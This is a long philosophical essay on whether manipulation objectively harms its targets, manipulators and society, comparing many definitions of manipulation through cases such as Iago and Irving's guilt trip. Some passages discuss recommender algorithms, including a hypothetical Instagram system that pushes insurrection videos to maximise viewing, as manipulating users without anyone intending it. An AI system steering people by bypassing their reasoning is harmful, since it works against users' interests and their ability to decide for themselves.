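# Manipulation as an objective harm to its targets, to manipulators and to society

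## What it means to call manipulation an objective harm

Manipulation means getting people to think, feel or act as one wants without reasoning with them or forcing them. Flattery, guilt trips and slanted sales talk are everyday examples. Until recently, philosophers mostly discussed it as part of other questions, such as whether a patient's consent to treatment is valid. People who condemn manipulation usually have in mind what it does to its target. A stronger claim is that manipulation is an objective harm, meaning that it does harm whether or not anyone minds or notices, and that it also harms the manipulator and society. No single author defends that whole claim, but parts of it appear in moral philosophy, political thought and psychology.

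The philosopher Robert Noggle opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. Reasoning with her has failed, and he is unwilling to use force. Noggle lists ten things Irving might try next, including making Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y, exaggerating the advantages of X, nagging her, threatening to sulk, and making her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his.

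Irving's failed first attempt was rational persuasion, which is influence that works by giving the target (the person the influence affects or is meant to affect) reasons she can assess for herself. If he had pulled a knife, that would have been coercion, which is influence by force or by threats that a reasonable person could not be expected to resist. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives an example of each, in which a man tries to get money from Valerie without manipulating her. Cody tells her to hand over her money or her life. Rick, who works for a charity, asks her for money by pointing to what he takes to be her moral reasons for helping people in need.

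Deception means getting someone to believe what is false. It overlaps with manipulation, but a teenager can manipulate by nagging for a new phone without hiding anything, and some deceivers don't seem to manipulate anyone. Todd borrows a case in which a man at a fork in the road lies to travellers bound for Pinsk and sends them to Minsk, perhaps because he gets a dollar for every car that arrives there. "Manipulation" seems too grand a word for his lie.

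As a working definition, manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that works against, or without regard to, the target's response to reasons. There are many competing definitions, and Shlomo Cohen, in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), suspects that no definition will be adequate.

### Harm and wrong

To harm someone is to make her worse off in some respect, while to wrong her is to treat her in a way she has a claim against. Harms and wrongs usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a friend promises to drive Tonya to the airport but can't be bothered to get up, and the plane she misses crashes. He has wronged her, but she is better off as a result. A shopkeeper who loses her customers to a better shop across the road is harmed, though nobody has wronged her. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, points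 out that even an earthquake does harm in the ordinary sense of the word.

The distinction between wrong and harm matters here because most philosophical work on manipulation is about the wrong. Noggle reports few if any defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target, since people sometimes manipulate others to benefit them and succeed. The more popular explanations are that it undermines the target's autonomy (roughly, her running her life as she sees fit) or that it treats her as a device to operate. One could accept either explanation and still deny that manipulation leaves her worse off. Feinberg suggests that liberals may need to take a similar view of interference in general, namely that infringing a person's autonomy can be seriously wrong even where the harm is trivial at most. So proving that Irving wronged Tonya would not by itself prove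 that he harmed her.

The words "in some respect" also matter, because a harm can be outweighed. Philosophers call an act pro tanto wrong when it is wrong in one respect that always counts, though other considerations can outweigh it. Noggle illustrates this by recasting Tonya as a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving as the FBI interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, Irving may be justified, but it would still have been better to learn the location some other way. Similarly, a surgeon who saves a patient's life but leaves a scar has harmed her in one respect and benefited her on balance. Showing that she was harmed in one respect takes different evidence from showing that she was harmed on balance.

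Harming someone need not leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Johansson and Risberg collect counterexamples in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. In one, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, and if he hadn't, he would have sprayed both. The Joker has plainly harmed Batman, though Batman is no worse off than he would otherwise have been. Harming someone also need not leave her worse off than she was before. In another case, a mother drugs her son as he recovers from a long illness, and some of his symptoms become chronic. She harms him, though he stays exactly as well off as he was before the drug. Johansson and Risberg propose that to harm someone just is to affect her well-being adversely. They concede that this may be less illuminating than rival analyses, but it gets such cases right.

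Both cases have counterparts in manipulation. Irving can't excuse his guilt trip by saying that Tonya's sister would have staged a worse one. Similarly, if a woman is learning to trust her own judgment and her husband keeps her doubting it, he can't excuse this by saying that she is no less confident than before.

### Three senses of "objective"

The word "objective" could mean at least three things here, and it is easy to argue for one and then claim another.

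To call manipulation an objective harm is to say that it harms someone whether or not that person notices it, minds it or would call it a harm. Feinberg gives some persuasive examples of harms that go unnoticed. In one, hundreds of people in a remote part of the country despise a man because of a libel, and he never finds out. In another, a man spends thirty years building up an institution, which collapses a month before his death. His friends hide the news and he dies contented. Feinberg thinks it fairly uncontroversial that this man suffered a grievous harm. He says that to want something is to want it to happen, and that the pleasant feeling of believing it has happened is only a dividend. Feinberg mentions drugs, hypnosis and "other forms of manipulation" as ways of producing that feeling even when the thing itself hasn't happened.

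The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* sets out an opposing view, the classical utilitarian position that a thwarted desire does not harm a person who never learns of it.

But Feinberg gives much better support for the claim that people can be harmed without noticing than for the claim that they can be harmed without minding. Most of the interests he discusses rest on wants. Writing a book or raising a family is part of someone's good because she wants it, and if she stopped wanting it, she would no longer have that interest. He makes an exception for what he calls welfare interests, such as health, which are good for people even if they don't want them. On his theory, the libel harms a man who never hears of it, but it is much less clear that it would harm a man who truly did not care what distant strangers thought of him, unless his bad reputation also damaged another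 of his interests.

The gap between noticing and minding causes particular difficulty in cases of manipulation, because manipulators often change what people want. Rabenberg's *Harm* describes a view of the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's that ties harm still more closely to the will. On this view, a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it clashes with her will or opens a severe gulf between her will and the condition. A thorough enough manipulator might change her will along with her condition, leaving no gulf between them.

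A harm can be independent of the victim's attitudes even if moral realism is false. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, but a harm to Tonya may be independent of her attitudes and still depend on somebody else's. In chess, a blunder is bad for White even if White is delighted with it, although people made up the rules that make it bad. Someone who thinks that all values rest on human attitudes can likewise say that having Irving steer her is bad for Tonya whatever she thinks of it, by standards that other people hold. This leaves open the hard question of why Tonya should care about those standards.

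Moral realism does not imply that such harms exist, either. A classical utilitarian can be a moral realist and think it objectively true that nothing harms a person unless it affects her experience.

"Objective" can also describe a definition. A moralised definition, such as "wrongful influence", makes manipulation wrong by definition. The philosopher Allen Wood argued against such definitions in 2014, in a passage that Noggle quotes. He held that moral argument should rest on "objective facts about a situation" and not just on people's feelings for or against it, so it is better to have words that pick out those facts. He had already taken this approach in *Exploitation* (1995), where he denied that exploitation is unjust by definition, described it as taking advantage of someone's vulnerability, and only then looked for the belief that makes people think it typically wrong.

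Wood's example of a moralised definition is murder as "wrongful homicide", and most philosophers, like Wood, avoid defining manipulation this way. Noggle adds that a definition can avoid this and still have moral significance. If we define manipulation by a feature that we have independent reason to dislike, such as deception, the definition helps to explain why the word sounds like an accusation. The working definition above is of this kind. It uses the normative notion of a reason, but it leaves open whether manipulation is wrong and whether it harms anyone. It should leave these questions open, because a harm built into the definition would tell us nothing about Tonya.

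### The claim as three theses

With those terms fixed, the claim divides into three theses:

1. **The target thesis.** Manipulating someone harms her.
2. **The manipulator thesis.** Manipulating other people harms the person who does it.
3. **The trust thesis.** Manipulation harms third parties by wearing away social trust, the readiness to rely on the word and good faith of people one cannot check.

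The theses differ in strength as well as in subject. The target thesis is that manipulation always harms its target in one respect. Even a target who gains on balance has had her response to reasons worked against or ignored, and according to the thesis that is a loss to her. A thesis about harm on balance could be, at most, that manipulation typically harms its target. Even this weaker claim has opponents. Patricia Greenspan recalls how Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence so much that his friends pay to do it for him, and she says no harm is done. Cohen, as Noggle reports, goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because it includes so much of the small tact that keeps people on good terms.

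Defenders of the manipulator thesis can sensibly say that manipulation typically harms people who make a practice of it or whose position depends on it. A single guilt trip does not ruin the person who uses it.

Manipulation erodes trust only when it is common enough, or discovered often enough, that people change how they treat one another. A single manipulation that nobody discovers doesn't reduce trust, although some of that trust is now misplaced. This harm therefore depends on what people notice, unlike the harm of a secret libel. It is still objective in a weaker sense, because people can be harmed by the decline of trust without seeing it as a loss or knowing what caused it.

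### How a manipulator might be manipulated

The manipulator thesis often comes in a more striking form, that manipulators are themselves manipulated. This has at least three readings.

A person who gets what he wants by manipulating others depends on them to keep responding, so he must watch them, please them and adjust himself to them. He may also serve a larger system, such as a firm or a regime, that manipulates him too.

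Another proposed harm is self-deception, in which the manipulator comes to believe his own story, against the evidence, because it suits his aims. The story may be about the facts or about how much good he is doing his targets.

On the remaining reading, impulses he has never examined control the manipulator. He can explain exactly how he will get Tonya to do X, but he has never asked himself why he is so set on it.

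Whether any of this is literally manipulation depends on whether manipulation needs a manipulator. Harrison (2015), in *Manipulation*, a review of the collection that contains Wood's 2014 chapter, explains that Wood looks only at what manipulation does to its victims, so his account allows manipulation without a manipulator. Marcia Baron, another contributor, requires an intention, though it need not be conscious and may be only an intention to influence, carried out recklessly. Impulses have no intentions, so if Baron is right, a man ruled by his impulses is manipulated only metaphorically, and a self-deceiver is literally manipulated only if one person can be both manipulator and target. The dependent manipulator is the most likely to be literally manipulated, provided that someone really is intentionally influencing him. Even if the phrase is a metaphor, the harm could still be real.

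Behind all three readings lies the same bare argument:

1. Manipulating other people puts you in condition X.
2. X is bad for you whether or not you mind it.
3. So manipulating other people harms you.

The first premise is that manipulating others puts you in X, which may be dependence, self-deception or rule by unexamined impulse. This is largely a factual claim, and it requires manipulation to cause X. Johansson and Risberg imagine an omniscient being who believes that Robin is in pain. Without the pain there would be no such belief, yet the belief does Robin no harm; it only indicates that something else has. Manipulation might be related to X in the same way. If people who never examine their impulses are the ones who start manipulating others, then manipulating is a symptom of their condition and does not harm them by producing it.

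The claim that manipulation harms people whether or not they mind it raises an older dispute about whether bad character is itself a harm. Socrates and the Stoics held that damage to one's character is the only genuine harm, and the Stoic Epictetus thought it redundant to punish a depraved criminal, who suffers enough by being the man he is. Feinberg disagrees. He imagines someone cold-hearted, greedy and vain who benefits from his dishonesty and has no wish to be better. Such a man, Feinberg says, is "both evil and well off", and vice is its own punishment only for people with a stake in being good. If Feinberg is right, showing that manipulation makes people worse is not enough to show that it harms them. Whatever manipulation damages would have to resemble health in Feinberg's scheme, something a person needs for almost any goal, so that a contented manipulator who cared nothing for virtue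 would still be worse off for losing it.

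## How manipulation differs from persuasion

Whether manipulation objectively harms people, by damaging something they need as they need health, depends partly on which influences count as manipulation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago uses hints and planted evidence to convince Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Few people would doubt that manipulation like Iago's harms its target, but the claim that all manipulation does so is much harder to believe if wearing a suit to a job interview also counts.

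Philosophers usually start by contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion, but they disagree about what persuasion has that manipulation lacks. Each definition tends to fit one kind of case very well and another poorly.

### Hidden influence

Noggle argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that manipulation doesn't have to bypass a person's reason. Using that test to distinguish it from persuasion would set the bar far too high, because none of the ten tactics Irving might try on Tonya bypasses her reasoning completely. When he sulks, she thinks about his sulking and decides what to do about it. Influence that did bypass reason could still be manipulation. If subliminal advertising worked as well as people tend to imagine, a "Drink Coke" message too brief to notice would send viewers to the fridge without any thought, and that would clearly be manipulation.

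Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence is too broad. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs may influence smokers without telling them anything new, and an appeal to the Golden Rule works partly by getting someone to imagine how it would feel to be treated the same way. Neither is obviously manipulative. One could reply that fear of cancer is perfectly rational, so the picture does appeal to reason. But that reply requires us to say which appeals to emotion are rational, which is close to the original question of how manipulation differs from persuasion.

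Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave a more exact version in 2019, which Noggle quotes: "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Framing fits this definition well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording for that reason influences the decision in a way the patient is unlikely to notice.

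A guilt trip can be manipulative without being hidden. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, cite Anne Barnhill's point that someone can be fully aware of a guilt trip and still feel the guilt and act on it. They add that people complain about manipulative advertising, such as adverts for camping gear that appear after an outdoor documentary. If manipulation had to be hidden, anyone who complained about it while it was happening would be misusing the word.

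Defenders of the hidden-influence view could class guilt trips as mild coercion, though a reasonable person can be expected to withstand someone's sighs. They would do better to reply that the manipulator's purpose is hidden, even if the influence is not. Radim Bělohrad, whom Noggle quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. That is true of Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but not of a teenager nagging for a new phone.

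### Trickery and pressure

Other definitions are based on the state in which the target ends up. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) held that norms govern our beliefs, desires and emotions, and that to act manipulatively is to try to get someone to violate them. A belief violates these norms if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. This kind of trickery therefore includes more than deception. Claudia Mills defined manipulation as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones.

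Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that she falls short of such ideals in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or likely not in the circumstances. This comes close to building harm into the definition, which would make the thesis that manipulation harms its targets partly true by stipulation. The definition also has trouble with nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) imagines a nudge that keeps him from booking a transatlantic flight, and thinks it may well manipulate him even though it serves his own aim of living carbon-neutrally.

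Iago manipulates Othello through trickery, giving him a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion and a rage that nothing Desdemona did could justify. But suppose Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship if she does Y, and he means it. He hasn't tricked her, because she believes nothing false and her worry suits the situation.

We need the idea of pressure to describe what Irving does here. In their 1986 book on informed consent, which Noggle quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but it would be awkward and difficult. They place manipulation in this region between persuasion and coercion. But Iago manipulates Othello without putting any pressure on him, so most philosophers who write about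 manipulative pressure claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

We could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow similarly defined it in 1978 as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Such a definition covers most cases but doesn't explain why one word should apply to two such different things. Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion would explain this, but some cases involve only one of them.

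In the more recent Mistake Account (2025), Noggle tries to identify what trickery and pressure have in common. On this account, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. In pressure, it is an akratic choice, a choice against one's own better judgment. For example, Tonya thinks she ought to do Y and that Irving's friendship isn't worth keeping on his terms, but she gives in because she can't face the row.

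A weak point in Noggle's theory is its claim that manipulative pressure always works by making people act against their better judgment. A father might calmly decide that buying his daughter a new phone is better than another month of her nagging. He hasn't acted against his better judgment, yet it seems natural to say that she manipulated him. Noggle writes that it remains to be seen whether this part of his theory will convince people.

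Rudinow describes a case that is a problem for any definition of manipulation that requires the target to make a mistake. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who takes him to the hospital and asks the staff to admit him. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him anyway. He seems to have manipulated both of them, though only the officer made a mistake. Mills would apply the word only to cases like the officer's, in which the manipulator changes something in the target's mind and not just her situation. But Irving's threat also changes Tonya's situation, since she can no longer do Y and keep his friendship, and such emotional blackmail is clearly manipulation.

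### Working against reasons, or without regard to them

Massimo Renzo, whom Noggle also quotes, says that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, causing those efforts to fall short. The target may fail to do what she has reason to do, or may do it for the wrong reason. On this view, manipulation uses the target's reasoning instead of bypassing it. For example, Othello draws roughly the conclusions that Iago's false evidence supports, and Iago's plan would fail if Othello didn't think about the evidence.

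Renzo's view faces a difficulty because there are many kinds of reasons. A smoker who craves a cigarette has a reason to light it, but her health gives her a reason not to. Whether a cigarette advert interferes with her response to her reasons depends on which reason we mean.

Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Such influence doesn't have to subvert anyone's rationality. In his main example, as retold by Jongepier and Klenk, a politician finds that her voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. But she doesn't care about the environment herself, and she would have used any other method that won more votes. Gorin thinks she manipulates the voters, even though they accept good arguments for a true conclusion.

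The example may be persuasive because the candidate seems to trick voters about herself, since they assume that she cares. If they knew she was an opportunist and voted for her because they expected her to keep a popular promise, it would be much less clear that she manipulated anyone, even though she would still choose her arguments only because they work.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, sides with Gorin and bases a definition, the indifference view, on such cases. On this view, someone manipulates when they try to influence another person toward a goal and their choice of method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to that person. Klenk used to call this carelessness, but he dropped the word because many manipulators plan with great care, even though they don't care whether their method shows the target any reason to do what they want. He has compared manipulation to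 bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

To be "aimed" in this sense, an influence must have a function, but nobody has to intend it. One of Klenk's examples is YouTube's "watch next" system, which will recommend an extremist video if that serves the goal it optimises for, whether or not the user has any reason to watch the video.

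The indifference view is too broad. People wear suits to interviews because suits work, and the view would seem to count this as manipulation. Klenk acknowledges that it might also count too many generative AI systems as manipulative, and that he still has to specify what revealing reasons involves. As a first step, he suggests comparing the method someone chose with the method that would have been chosen to reveal reasons. But Gorin's politician gave the same arguments that an honest campaigner would have given, so by that test she would seem not to be manipulative.

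### A cluster of features

After this many counterexamples, some philosophers stop looking for a definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and several other features, none of which is either necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen, whose doubts about definitions appear in *An Elusive Concept*, developed the idea in his 2025 book. As Noggle summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well that metaphor fits depends on six features:

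- the influencer intends to influence the target in this mechanical way;
- the influence works by "getting into the target's head";
- it exploits her psychological vulnerabilities;
- it is not transparent;
- it has effects on her that she does not want;
- it departs from what people would expect in the situation.

An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and most of them come in degrees, so no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence.

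Cohen's view explains why the rival definitions all seemed partly right. It also fits the results of an unpublished experiment that Klenk reports. He and two colleagues showed people short descriptions of paradigm cases, including Othello's, and asked whether the targets had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. The participants agreed that the cases were manipulation but disagreed about the underlying condition. Klenk thinks a single deeper condition must lie behind their answers, but the answers are at least as easy to explain without one. However, the researchers chose the four options in advance, so the experiment can't show much about other conditions.

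A cluster of features won't settle hard cases, because two careful people can agree about every feature of an influence and still weigh the features differently. Jongepier and Klenk think manipulation can be studied anyway. They borrow a comparison with geologists, who study mountains without knowing exactly where hills stop and mountains begin.

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. A similar argument threatens the thesis that manipulation always harms its target in one respect. That thesis requires something harmful to be present every time, and a cluster concept gives us no reason to expect that.

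### Six cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same six cases, with the details fixed. Iago acts as he does in the play. Irving's guilt trip is completely open, and Tonya feels guiltier than a change of plan deserves. The smoking warning is an accurate picture of a diseased lung. The interview candidate normally wears jeans. An employer enrols new staff in a pension unless they tick a box, knowing that most won't bother. A woman selling her house truthfully tells a buyer that the roof is new and doesn't mention that the cellar floods. Many of the verdicts are inferences, because the works that propose these definitions don't contain verdicts on most of the cases.

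| Account | Iago | Open guilt trip | Smoking warning | Interview suit | Default option | True but selective statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | No | No | If staff wouldn't easily notice | Yes |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes, the guilt is excessive | No, the fear suits the danger | If meant to mislead | No | Yes |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | Yes | Yes | No | If meant to mislead | If staff stay in through inertia | Yes |
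| Inducing mistakes | Yes | Yes | No | If it misleads | If staff stay in against their own judgment | Yes |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes | If chosen only because it works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster of features | Paradigm case | Strong case | Weak case | Weak case | Middling case | Fairly strong case |

The definitions in the table disagree about the guilt trip because the hidden-influence definition depends on what Tonya can see, and she can see everything. The others depend on what the guilt does to her or why Irving chose it. The definitions divide differently over the smoking warning. On the indifference view, two health ministries could print the same picture and only one of them be manipulating smokers, because one chose it to make a real danger vivid and the other chose it because it cut sales. The same sentence can likewise be a lie from one person and an honest mistake from another,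 so this result is less absurd than it may sound.

Interviewers expect candidates to wear suits, and most know that a suit reveals little about how someone usually dresses. An interviewer who allows for this has not been misled. The indifference view still implies a different answer from the other views, because the candidate chose the suit for its effect.

Default options are harder to classify. Defenders of nudges often argue that choosing a helpful default can't be manipulative, because a form has to have some default. Noggle replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this doesn't settle the matter. He gives the case of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. Jones still may not deliberately bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. What happens in each employee's mind seems more important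 than whether a default is unavoidable. One employee reads the form, decides that a pension is a good idea and leaves the opt-out box blank. Another leaves it blank without reading the form. Only the first has responded to a reason, although the employer did the same thing to both.

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people who tacitly disagree about what manipulation is may argue past each other about its ethics. This could happen with the claim that manipulation harms its targets. If manipulation is something that goes wrong in the target's mind, that fault is always at least a candidate for the harm. If it depends instead on how the influencer chooses his means, a target can end up with true beliefs and sound reasons, as the politician's voters do, and it is hard to say what she has lost.

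The working definition covers both influence that works against the target's response to reasons and influence that works without regard to it. It classifies Iago, the guilt trip and the seller sensibly, and it doesn't count the smoking warning as manipulation if the picture is there to make a real danger vivid. Unfortunately, it does count the suit. Dropping "without regard to" would exclude the suit, but probably also YouTube's "watch next" system. It seems better to keep the wide definition and accept that some manipulation is trivial. A defender of the target thesis must then either say that the suit harms the interviewer very slightly or drop "always" from the thesis.

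### Whose standard counts

If manipulators get people to have faulty beliefs and emotions, we need a standard for what counts as faulty. Noggle in 1996 and Mills both used the influencer's own standard, so a manipulator tries to put the target into a state that the manipulator regards as faulty. Lying is similar, since a man who says what he believes is false has lied even if it turns out to be true. Others, including Jason Hanna, use the facts as the standard, so the target's state must actually be faulty. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

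A sincere fanatic might tell a teenager, in terrifying detail, that the world will end in March unless she joins his sect. If we judge him by his own beliefs, he isn't manipulating her, because he thinks the situation calls for terror, just as someone who shouts "Fire!" in a building he believes is burning thinks it calls for alarm. He is manipulating her if the test is whether her terror fits the facts. But that test also seems to count a doctor who honestly but mistakenly thinks a harmless food is dangerous and uses a gruesome picture to scare a patient off it, and calling the doctor "manipulative" sounds unfair.

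Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's definition the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept, but thinks it needs to change. Werner argues that such an account is plausible and sufficiently determinate only if it considers whether the influencer's beliefs about the recipient's ideal state are valid. The case of the fanatic gives some reason to agree, since it would be strange if people could stop being manipulators just by becoming more deluded.

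The influencer's standard is useful for deciding how much to blame someone. The facts matter more for deciding whether a target has been harmed, because the teenager's terror harms her just as much whether or not the man believes what he says.

A fanatic can also be sincere about his message without being sincere in his methods. If he keeps recruits short of sleep because tired people stop arguing, he is knowingly putting them in a state that is bad for thinking, which is manipulation by any standard. On the indifference view, whether he manipulates the teenager depends on whether he chose his methods to show the teenager his reasons or because they bring in recruits, however sincerely he believes the world is ending.

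### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that philosophers have placed on manipulators. The general requirement is that a manipulator can form intentions and act on them. The specific requirement is that he has an intention with a particular content. For example, Noggle's 1996 condition is that the manipulator intends the target to violate a norm.

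They also report Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but says that she didn't mean to and didn't realise she was doing it. The apology sounds odd, and Baron takes this to show that manipulation can't be unintentional. But the apology contains two excuses, and the second, that the speaker didn't realise, might be true even on Baron's view, because the intention Baron requires need not be conscious.

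In an example from Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks don't pay her enough attention. Noggle writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it is plausible both that the presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne even thinks that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

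If Joan isn't manipulating anyone, then small children, who may be too young for complicated intentions, may not be manipulating their parents either, and parents will find that hard to accept. Joan's case is therefore a good reason to doubt the specific requirement, at least if the intention has to be conscious. It doesn't count against the general requirement, because Joan has plenty of intentions and may well have an unconscious wish for her relatives to feel guilty.

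Machines give reason to doubt that manipulation requires intention. The philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson defend an account of manipulation without intentions, which they summarise in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people videos and adverts that interest them, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows users of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, along with adverts for guns. Some users like the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. Something seems to have manipulated the second group, even though the engineer had no idea that this would happen.

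If we ignore intentions altogether, however, we count too many people as manipulators. In another of their examples, Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with. He is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's face has influenced him in a way that bypasses his rational decision-making, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

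They solve this by counting a feature or behaviour as manipulation only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and is also there partly because of this tendency. The algorithm qualifies, since it shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. The stranger's face does not qualify, since its effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger has it.

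In an encyclopedia entry, Noggle attributes to these philosophers the view that machines manipulate in a looser sense than people do. They claim more in their own summary, where they deny that talk of machines manipulating people is metaphorical or imprecise and say that algorithms "really can manipulate people". But an unplanned rumour that survives because it scares people into passing it on without thinking seems to meet their condition as well as the algorithm does, which would make it a manipulator too. That odd result may be acceptable, since the rumour does resemble the algorithm.

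### Being manipulated without a manipulator

Even if no machine can manipulate, people might still be manipulated by one. Klenk argues that what manipulators do and what it is to be manipulated are separate questions, and that philosophers have concentrated on the first and neglected the second. He holds that behaviour, which can include beliefs and emotions, is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. An injustice is the violation of a right or entitlement, and it can be very small.

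Klenk supports this by changing the story of *Othello*. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago had led him to it. If Iago were a robot, Othello would be in the same condition. But if a bad dream had caused Othello's suspicion, his behaviour would be tragic and mistaken but not manipulated. According to Klenk, the injustice disappears in this last version.

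Klenk also considers a possible counterexample from chess. Iago makes moves that suggest an attack on one side of the board, Othello defends that side, and Iago attacks on the other. Some people would call this manipulation even though Iago has done nothing wrong. Klenk replies that Othello was fooled but not manipulated, because the rules of chess don't require a player to care about his opponent's reasons.

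Under Klenk's definition, a person can be manipulated without an agent manipulating them, because an injustice doesn't require an agent. Before there was a term for sexual harassment, for example, women lacked the concepts to describe their own experience, and such a lack can be an injustice to a social group even if nobody is now committing it. Similarly, if people are entitled to the truth and a recommender system makes them more likely to believe that an election was rigged, an injustice may explain their belief. They would then have been manipulated, whatever the system's capacities. Klenk says he is no longer sure whether technology itself is the kind of thing that can be manipulative.

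Klenk's account has two serious problems. One is that the phrase "in the relevant sense" is unclear. He discusses the philosopher David Enoch's example of a hostage who finds a piano in the cellar where she is held and develops a passion for playing it. The kidnapping is an injustice that led to her passion, but nobody has manipulated her into loving the piano. Klenk says that the passion would have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice, presumably if, for instance, a storm had trapped her there. But Othello's suspicion would also have arisen if an honest but mistaken friend had shown him the same evidence. Without a rule for which circumstances count as similar, the test can't distinguish the two cases.

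The other problem with Klenk's definition is that it seems to count coercion as manipulation. When Cody threatens at knifepoint to kill Valerie unless she hands over her money, he violates her rights, and the violation explains why she pays. That seems to meet the definition, though robbery at knifepoint is the standard example of coercion. The same problem affects one of Klenk's own examples, a city with underpasses so low that they prevent some people from reaching the beach. He concludes that the architecture manipulates them, but it would be more natural to say that it keeps them out, since it does so whatever they think or want.

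Klenk has good reason to separate being manipulated from manipulating, but injustice doesn't seem to distinguish people who are manipulated from people who are robbed or obstructed. The condition proposed by Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson works better, because it requires the influence to bypass people's rational decision-making and to exist partly because it does so. The Instagram algorithm meets this condition, but the low underpasses don't.

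If manipulation does not require intention, a system can literally manipulate a person even though nobody designed it to, and more manipulators might themselves be manipulated. Suppose a firm copied its bonus scheme from a competitor years ago, and the scheme has survived because it stops the salespeople from asking whether customers need the product. Nobody at the firm has noticed this effect or intends it. Baron would have to say that no one manipulates the salespeople, however badly the scheme affects them. If intention is unnecessary, the scheme manipulates the salespeople while they manipulate their customers.

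## Whether manipulation harms people who benefit from it or never notice

It is easy to believe that manipulation harmed Othello, who ends up a murderer, but much harder to believe that it harms someone who gains from it and never finds out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle describes a target who gains. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her to keep her from returning.

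Comparing two versions of the story helps isolate what the manipulation does to Tonya. In the honest version, Irving reminds her of what her partner did and how little his last promises were worth, and she leaves for good. In the other, Irving puts a photograph where she will find it, showing her partner with his arm around a woman Irving knows is the partner's cousin. Tonya thinks the woman is his lover and leaves for good out of jealousy.

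Everything else is the same in both cases. The honest talk upsets her as much as the photograph does, and a year later she has the same flat, job and relief at having got out. She never learns about the cousin. Irving tells nobody and never does anything like it again.

In both versions, Irving leaves her better off than if he had done nothing, so the trick does not harm her on balance. But the thesis is that manipulation always harms its target in at least one respect, and a single case in which nothing is worse for the target would refute it.

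### What could be worse for her

The answer depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. According to desire-based theories, what matters is whether she gets what she wants, even if she doesn't know it. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

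Hedonists have to say that the photograph did Tonya no harm, because her experiences are equally pleasant in both versions. They have a similar problem with the cases in *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, which discusses attempts to make people feel better that seem "misguided and objectionable". The paper calls these attempts manipulative. If such an attempt works and has no bad effects later, hedonists can't say that it harmed the person.

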